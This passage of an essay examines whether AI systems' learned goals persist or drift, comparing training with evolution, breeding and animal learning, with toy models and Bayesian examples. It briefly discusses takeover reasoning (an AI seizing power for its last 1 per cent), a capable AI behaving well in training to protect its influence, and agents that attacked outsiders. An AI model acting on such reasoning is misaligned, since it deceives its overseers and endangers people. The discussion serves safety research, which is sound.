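How much autonomy is dangerous then depends on how well feedback keeps up. Suppose that each round of new options adds 1 unit of mismatch between the learned and the intended goal, and that supervisors then remove a fraction s of the total. If m is the mismatch left after the previous round, the new mismatch is

m_new = (1 − s)(m + 1)

If the mismatch grows by 1 unit between corrections and supervisors remove a share s of it each time, the amount left after each correction settles at (1 − s)/s. That is 1 unit if they remove half and 9 units if they remove a tenth. Without any correction, the mismatch grows indefinitely. The calculation leaves out the case that worries Soares and Yudkowsky most, in which one large jump in ability does irreversible harm before the next correction.

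Developers would need to correct models less if they could predict how training would generalize. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ with each training run. Critics reply that training models to be helpful would hardly work as well as it does if the results were that unpredictable. They also point to regularities in how networks learn. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues showed that a continuous path can connect the solutions from separate training runs, with the network still performing well along it. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues found that different networks can learn such similar internal representations that one can use another's without extra training. But networks with similar performance and representations could still pursue different goals. Maze agents whose training differed only in the random seed sometimes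 pursued different goals.

Research on language models is also mixed. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes training as fairly reliable in familiar conditions, but notes that how models generalize has repeatedly surprised researchers. Emergent misalignment was one such surprise, though according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), its spread is quite predictable. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each new prompt was to the harmful training examples. In all twelve settings, the fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on prompts that were closer to those examples.

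That method requires knowing which prompts the model will receive. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets a test that is closer to what developers need. A forecaster learns from the behaviour of 12 weaker models after fine-tuning, then predicts how 5 stronger models will behave after fine-tuning on unfamiliar data. The test compares its predictions with those of simple rules, such as expecting each model to do what most of the weaker models did after the same training.

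Good values do not always generalize far either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared training on documents about well-behaved AI with training on documents about misaligned AI. The resulting models scored differently on tests close to those documents, but similarly on more distant tests, including realistic conversations and agent tasks. By contrast, the broad gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues got from reinforcement learning also withstood adversarial pressure. How far values generalize evidently depends on how developers train them, so neither general rule is enough to predict what a particular model will do.

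### Fragile goals and fragile value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that even a slight difference between a learned goal and the intended one could matter enormously. For example, a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, which would make the future nearly worthless to us.

One critic doubts that such a mind would lack curiosity, since new information is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky answers that, unlike humans, who value novelty for its own sake, it would explore only as much as that served its goals, then keep repeating the best thing it had found.

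The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version of the general claim, in which value is fragile if, when two agents have slightly different values, a future that one optimizes very intensely will by default be worth little to the other. This differs from the claim that goals are fragile. A goal could persist perfectly and still lead to a terrible result because it was slightly wrong from the start, or it could change a little with almost no harm if the outcomes it favoured were nearly as good.

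Suppose a town has 10 units of resources to spend on food (x) and medicine (y). It needs both, so the real value of an allocation is xy. The town asks an AI system to provide as much food as possible and forgets to mention medicine. The last column shows what the value would be if the two goods could replace each other.

| Food | Medicine | Unused | System's score | Value if both are needed (xy) | Value if either will do (x + y) |
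|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the system uses spare resources to produce more food, which makes the town better off. Once those run out, it can get more food only by giving up medicine, and the highest score leaves the town with no medicine. If food could replace medicine, leaving medicine out of the score would do no harm. The fragility therefore comes from the omission combined with a fixed budget, strong optimization and goods that can't replace each other.

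Other errors are less serious. A system with the goal x⁰·⁶y⁰·⁴, which gives food somewhat too much weight, would choose 6 units of food and 4 of medicine, for a value of 24 instead of 25. But a system with the goal 0.51x + 0.49y would again buy no medicine, even though the weights are almost equal, because it would treat food and medicine as interchangeable. So how close a goal seems to the right one is a poor guide to how much damage it would do.

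*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case and identifies the conditions under which pursuing any incomplete proxy without limit makes the real value arbitrarily low. It also shows that people can do better by updating the proxy over time. In the example, the town could stop at the second row and add medicine to the goal. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also considers a model in which value is a product of factors, so a future that scores zero on any one of them is worth nothing.

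*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that a good proxy matters more as systems become more capable, because they can exploit subtler gaps between the proxy and the real aim. In mathematics, though, that gap can disappear. The paper proposes training a system on many proxies that each capture part of the aim, then testing it on others it hasn't seen. Another approach is to limit how hard a system optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on that idea.

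Carlsmith also questions whether future systems must optimize so intensely. An AI with slightly odd ideas of honesty and helpfulness is much closer to what people want than one that cares only about paperclips, and it is unclear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its ideas before the results diverged badly. Carlsmith isn't persuaded that dividing power among many AI systems would help, because their combined efforts might still leave out something people value.

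The usual argument that an AI would seize power does not depend on fragile value either. An AI that expected to get 99 per cent of what it wants in a world run by people could still have a reason to take over for the last 1 per cent, if doing so were easy enough. Fragility matters more when a takeover would be risky, because the AI would have much more to gain by taking the risk if a future run by humans were nearly worthless to it.

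### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that arguments of this kind prove too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, he summarizes the reasoning as follows. Knowing how training or selection shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want later in very different conditions. A powerful mind with unpredictable wants will probably kill us to get what it wants, and it probably won't be happy or have anything else of value. Hanson objects that human descendants will also change through selection and culture, and may become far more powerful than people who don't change. By the same reasoning, we should expect our descendants to be murderous and joyless.

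Some people told Hanson that AI would change faster than humans, or that human desires are harder to reshape. Hanson replies that human culture also changes quickly and makes people's desires quite pliable. He also doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds, that an AI's training is no guide to what it will want later, and that people can influence AI only at the start. There might be a long period in which people respond to what AI systems do and reward good behaviour.

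The best reply appears in the comments on Hanson's review. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but engineers who understand engines can still improve their design. Random changes to the blueprint will sooner or later stop the engine from working. Similarly, beings who value joy can deliberately create others who value it, and the danger comes from leaving the result to chance.

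This reply explains how values could survive great changes, but it separates humans from AI less cleanly than it seems to. Nobody steers most cultural change, and AI developers do try to choose their models' values. The difference is how well people can predict the results of the changes they make. Parents can predict better because their children inherit brains much like their own. Herd observes that a kind ten-year-old is unlikely to become a sadist by twenty, since the inborn mechanisms behind empathy keep working as the child learns. A language model has no such mechanisms unless training happens to produce something equivalent.

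Hanson's objection therefore counts against the strong claim that a mind's later goals can't be predicted at all from its training, but much less against the claim that developers can't yet predict them well enough to rely on the predictions.

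## What animal and human evidence can show about artificial systems

The table sets the nine cases side by side.

| Case | Kind of shift | Did learning continue? | Did the goal persist? | Did it still match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents | A proxy came apart from the intended goal | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Maze agents trained twice | Training on a new goal | Yes | Largely, alongside the new one | Only partly |
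| Language models trained further | Training that was narrow, or opposed earlier values | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Language-model agents | Long tasks, obstacles, unfamiliar settings | Not in the weights | Mostly, with some drift | Not when they attacked outsiders |
| Animals in altered habitats | A cue came apart from its benefit | Rarely in time | Yes | No |
| Rats | The reward or the rat's needs changed | Yes, but not about the lever | Bodily drives did, work for a particular food varied | Not when a habit or an outdated value took over |
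| Fostered sheep and goats, voles without a receptor | A mother of another species, or a receptor missing from birth | Yes | In males, much less in females; untested in voles | Not in the males, but in the females and most voles |
| Human reproduction | Contraception, wealth and long schooling | Yes | Probably | Less than before |
| Human values | A new country, cheap heroin, medicine | Yes | It varied | Rarely measured |

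In most of these cases, the system kept pursuing something it had pursued before the change, and the usual problem was that this goal no longer suited the new conditions. The cases differ most in what happened next. Nothing corrected the CoinRun agent during its test or the mayfly on the road. The maze agents did train again, but on mazes that didn't contradict their old goal, whereas a few contradictory examples were enough to make a language model abandon its charter. New experience alone doesn't determine whether a goal changes, though, since fostered males and females lived in the same flocks and only the females changed.

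### Which process resembles training

Whether the animal and human rows tell us anything about the artificial ones depends partly on which biological process we compare with training.

| Process | What changes, and when | What decides which changes last |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, once a generation | Which animals leave descendants |
| Selective breeding | Genes, once a generation | The breeder's choice of parents |
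| Learning within a life | Connections in the brain, all the time | Mostly inborn rewards and errors in prediction |
| Training a neural network | Weights, after each batch of examples | A score that the developers choose |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection. Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that developers write before training starts. The code specifies a network, a learning rule and a reward, and running it produces a trained system. Similarly, the genome builds a brain that can learn, and years of experience produce an adult with particular goals. Evolution corresponds to developers revising the code between training runs.

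In an Asterisk essay on the biology behind this view, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and starts out knowing very little, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has largely fixed. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards. It can't recognize a learned idea such as "a scientist I admire", so Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict its reactions, which connects learned ideas to inborn responses. The details remain unproven, but the theory fits the finding that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put its most specific instructions.

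If Byrnes is right, some cases are closer to AI than others. A mayfly's attraction to polarized light is presumably inborn, so a mayfly on asphalt resembles a program with a badly written rule more than a network that has learned the wrong goal. The fostered males and the rats learned during their lives what to pursue, so they are better comparisons.

Comparing training to learning within a lifetime, however, leaves out developers' control over what is rewarded. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, developers can choose what to reward, as breeders can, while people can't choose what their brains reward, which sometimes includes cruelty and cheating. No single comparison covers both how a network learns and how much control its developers have.

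### Whether the mechanism has to be the same

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that a comparison is informative only if the same causes operate in both cases. Pope mainly disputes Soares's prediction that AI abilities will suddenly jump and good conduct will fail to keep up, as supposedly happened with humans.

Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let people pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large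 network, so no comparable speedup is available to them.

Pope also denies that contraception shows a trained system going wrong in a new environment, because ancestral and modern people are separate training runs. They started with similar genes but learned from different experiences, so their different behavior is unsurprising. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was a single trained network tested in two settings.

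To show how misleading a comparison can be, Pope imagines a car company called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this, even though they also want to prevent explosions.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that if a company that used landmines came to dominate the car market, that would be a good reason to trust carmakers less. He says the point that each person is a fresh training run isn't reassuring either, because it means the goals a system learns depend heavily on its data and training conditions, and AI developers keep changing both.

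Mowshowitz also argues that if human abilities had grown slowly and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, we would surely have been less worried about AI. Observing the opposite must therefore make us at least somewhat more worried. Pope replies that such a world is nearly impossible, and that we would expect the human outcome whether or not any general rule applies to AI.

Some made-up numbers show that both can be right. Suppose we give a 50 per cent chance to a general rule that powerful learners stop pursuing what shaped them. If the rule holds, the chance that humans turn out as they did is 99 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is still 95 per cent, for reasons peculiar to evolution. Then the human outcome raises the probability of the rule to

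0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

while the opposite outcome would have lowered it to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

The human case is evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but very weak evidence if Pope is right about how predictable it was.

Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone knows enough to be so confident about the cause. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit points out that animals also pass information to their young through imitation, chemical signals and structures such as beaver dams, so less learning was lost at death than Pope assumes. Perhaps what mattered most was the start of cultural evolution, a second optimization process that was faster than genetic evolution and had different objectives. Present differences between humans and apes can't settle the question, because thousands of generations of living with culture have changed human genes too. Similarly, chihuahuas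 are more loyal than wolves, but this doesn't show that excess loyalty turned wolves into chihuahuas.

Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's explanation of the jump in abilities more than it weakens the point about separate training runs. That point is sound and removes much of the resemblance between contraception and CoinRun, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Some people were already adults when the pill arrived, and they started using it with desires they had formed before it existed. They were the same individuals in a new situation, although they were still learning, unlike the CoinRun agent in its test.

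### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests animal breeding instead. He thinks people bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

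The closest thing to a test is an experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in the Soviet Union in 1959 and Lyudmila Trut later continued. In each generation, they bred the silver foxes that reacted most tamely to people. Within a few decades, most foxes in the selected line sought human contact instead of fleeing or biting. Breeders can therefore change an animal's disposition towards people quickly by selecting for it directly, which supports the first part of Christiano's claim.

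The foxes can't test the second part, and they are least informative about the systems that most worry Yudkowsky. Nobody made the foxes more intelligent than their keepers or gave them power over people, and they had no idea what the breeders were looking for. Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any motive might behave well in training, because good behaviour protects its future influence. Foxes can't use that strategy, but language models already often suspect that someone is testing them.

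*Selective breeding* makes a similar case with dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. But the essay also describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humans with ideal owners who play with them more. Dogs' good behaviour towards their present owners doesn't show what they would do if they could design new ones.

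Defenders of the comparison with evolution add that breeding has side effects on traits breeders aren't watching. People who bred pugs for their looks also gave them breathing problems. They also argue that breeders know the basic nature of the animal they start with, while a developer's initial network could turn into many different things.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers nevertheless have better tools than breeders. A breeder must wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes, whereas training adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the score. This makes training more efficient at removing behaviour that developers can see and penalize, but the advantage does not extend to side effects that no one has measured, such as the misconduct that appeared only when a question contained a cue from the training data.

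Another of Christiano's reasons for optimism is that supervisors needn't be far less intelligent than the system they train. Developers can increase a model's abilities gradually and use a nearly as capable model to help oversee it. Breeding is a good comparison for this kind of repeated correction but a poor one for a sudden change in what the system can do, since breeders never have to judge how an animal reacts to abilities that no animal has had.

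### The exchange between MacAskill and Gillen

The philosopher William MacAskill raised similar objections in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that AI developers are trying to build models that pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution did not select for fitness in environments its creatures had never met. Developers can observe a model in many different situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also shape a single mind in detail, use tools to look inside it, and train away a desire for power, which evolution often favored.

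Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misread the argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution to make the modest point that the relation between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The conclusion that alignment is unrealistically difficult needs several more premises, including that some complications are hard to find or repair and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's list doesn't refute the modest point, but it is relevant to those premises, since testing and looking inside AIs help developers find problems and finer control helps them make repairs.

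One reader thought few people would interpret the book so precisely. In practice, training includes checking partly trained models and making adjustments, and the reader couldn't remember the book carefully discussing how that would affect the outcome.

Gillen's version is the stronger argument, but it relies much less on evolution. Its claim is that developers can't find or repair faulty goals, and the best evidence for or against that comes from AI. Neither Gillen nor MacAskill needs the examples of mayflies and condoms to continue the argument. Cues that reveal hidden misconduct support Gillen, as does researchers' failure to find the cheese-tracking machinery in the maze network. The success of training on examples with ethical explanations supports MacAskill.

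### What a comparison can be used for

A single well-established case can prove that something is possible, provided the claim is general enough to include that case. Human evolution shows that a process that favours one effect can produce minds that pursue something else, and this conclusion doesn't depend on brains and neural networks being similar in detail. But showing that an artificial network can also pursue something other than what its training favoured requires a case from a network, which the coin and cheese experiments provided. Evolution is now more useful as an illustration of this possibility than as proof of it.

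We can estimate how often goals persist or fail only if the known cases are a fair sample and the causes at work in them also operate in the systems we want to predict. No biological case in the table meets both conditions, so we can't convert the share of beetles or rats that pursue the wrong thing into a probability that the next language model will.

Biology can also suggest mechanisms for researchers to test in AI, if they have a reasonably precise account of what happens in the animal. They don't have to assume that animals and AI systems work alike, because their experiments test whether they do. In the case of blocking, for example, the maze agents showed the same pattern as animals.

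In 2022, Turner and Pope argued for studying people in this way. The claim that evolution favoured kindness doesn't explain how a child comes to care about anyone. A useful explanation would identify the inborn rewards, the experiences and the kind of learning that together produce care. Developers could use it without repeating evolution, just as the aerodynamics of bird flight also apply to aircraft that lift loads no bird could.

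A critic replied that human kindness may depend on people having roughly equal power. Someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might never have learned to cooperate. Supporters point to parents who love small children and to people who care about animals. These examples show that people can care for the weak, but they don't fully answer the criticism because these people grew up among equals.

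Pope also draws hope from the large differences in how caring people are. Finding the most caring person among 1,000 takes only about ten halvings of the group. If so little selection makes a large difference, whatever produces care can probably be strengthened further. The argument is plausible within the human range, but it doesn't show how far beyond that range care could be strengthened.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review several ways to apply neuroscience to AI safety. One is to infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour and brain recordings. They would reproduce selected features of the human mind, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, rather than copy all of it, since people wage war and favour their own groups, and even identical twins can lead very different lives.

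The animal experiments also suggest tests for AI systems. Researchers could run a devaluation test on an AI agent by making a resource useless after training and seeing whether the agent still collects it. The vole experiments suggest removing a component from a trained network and training another network without it from the start. If the first network lost the goal but the second acquired it, training must have built a substitute for the component. The fostering experiments suggest teaching networks the same lesson early or late in training to see whether it has an unusually lasting effect at some stage.

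Mechanisms from the human brain may transfer poorly to present systems. Byrnes expects future general AI to have a brain-like division between learning and steering, but Asterisk acknowledges that if large language models are enough for general AI, this model of the brain may be of little use to AI safety. Even if we understood human steering perfectly, the same approach might not work for a superintelligence.

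### A worked example

Doubt about the mechanism weakens a comparison, and a Bayesian calculation with invented numbers can illustrate by how much. Suppose a human value persisted after a change of circumstances, and we want to know whether a similar value in an AI system will also persist. Before considering the human case, we put the probability at 50%.

If people and the AI share the mechanism responsible, the human result is much more likely in a world where the AI's value will persist (0.9) than in one where it won't (0.2). If they don't share it, the human result is equally likely either way (0.5 and 0.5). Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they share the mechanism. Then the overall probability of the human result is

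if the AI's value will persist: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

if it won't: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44

Because the chances started out even, the new probability that the AI's value will persist is

0.58 / (0.58 + 0.44) ≈ 57%

The human result changes the estimate by only seven points, though it would look impressive on its own. The next table shows how the estimate depends on the chance of a shared mechanism.

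| Chance of a shared mechanism | Probability that the AI's value persists |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 82% |

The calculation already assumes that the human value persisted, so studying more people couldn't raise the 57 per cent figure. An experiment that raised the chance of a shared mechanism from 20 to 50 per cent would raise that figure by another ten percentage points. This is a good reason to test mechanisms in AI rather than collect more human examples.

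### Survivors and a single lineage

The biological record also leaves out many failures. Suppose 100 animal populations face a new environment, and the old drives still suit it in half of them. All 50 of those populations survive, but 45 of the other 50 die out. A biologist who arrives later finds 55 populations and sees that the drives suit the environment in 50 of them, or 91 per cent, although the true success rate was 50 per cent. Present animals come from ancestors that survived many earlier changes, so their drives may look more dependable than drives generally are.

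This bias works against biologists' tendency to report striking traps, and no one knows which is larger. Evidence from AI research is also selected, because developers try to release models that pass their tests and researchers often design experiments to produce failures. Neither the released models nor the experimental ones are a random sample of what training can produce.

The human case is also hard to generalize from, because humans are the only known species whose culture has taken it so far from what evolution selected for. Kulveit notes that evolution kept the brains of other species mostly in line with that. The human outcome could be what happens once a species becomes clever enough, or it could be an accident of one lineage. The eight billion people alive aren't independent observations, because they inherited their basic drives from the same ancestors. Researchers can retrain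 artificial agents from a new random seed, but nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether people would again want sex more than descendants.

### Copying, editing and learning from human text

Even a shared learning mechanism could have different effects in AI because developers can copy a trained system exactly. They can test identical copies in thousands of situations, which makes AI much easier to study than people. But the copies also share any fault, so a million of them may all make the same mistake, without the differences in values that allow people to restrain each other.

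Communities may account for some of the stability that psychologists find in individuals. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that restrain people do not yet restrain AI systems. The soldiers who gave up heroin mentioned the disapproval of family and friends and the fear of arrest. An AI system with the same motives but without those social restraints might behave quite differently.

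Developers can also change a model's weights directly or train it on new examples within hours. They can repair a bad goal this way, but anyone with access to the weights can also damage a good one. Adults have no real equivalent, so the slow change of human values over several years is weak evidence of how well a model would withstand deliberate retraining. If a model's weights stay fixed after release, it may be more stable than a person, because ordinary experience can't gradually change its values. But it also has no inborn reward to renew those values, like the one that may renew a parent's care for a child.

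Language models complicate the comparison further because they learn from human writing. A model can resemble a person by imitating people, without having anything like the brain's steering circuits. Its similarity to people in ordinary conversation is therefore poor evidence that its values will persist for the same reasons human values do. The resemblance might end in situations people have never written about.

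Human text gives language models one advantage over evolved animals. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, and a dog's genome can't contain the idea of an ideal companion, but a language model can explain both. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats this as a reason for hope, while accepting that a model may understand a value without being motivated by it. To distinguish imitation of humans from a mechanism shared with them, researchers could train agents without any human text, using rewards modelled on those of a brain. If these agents developed care for others and it persisted in a new setting, imitation couldn't explain it.
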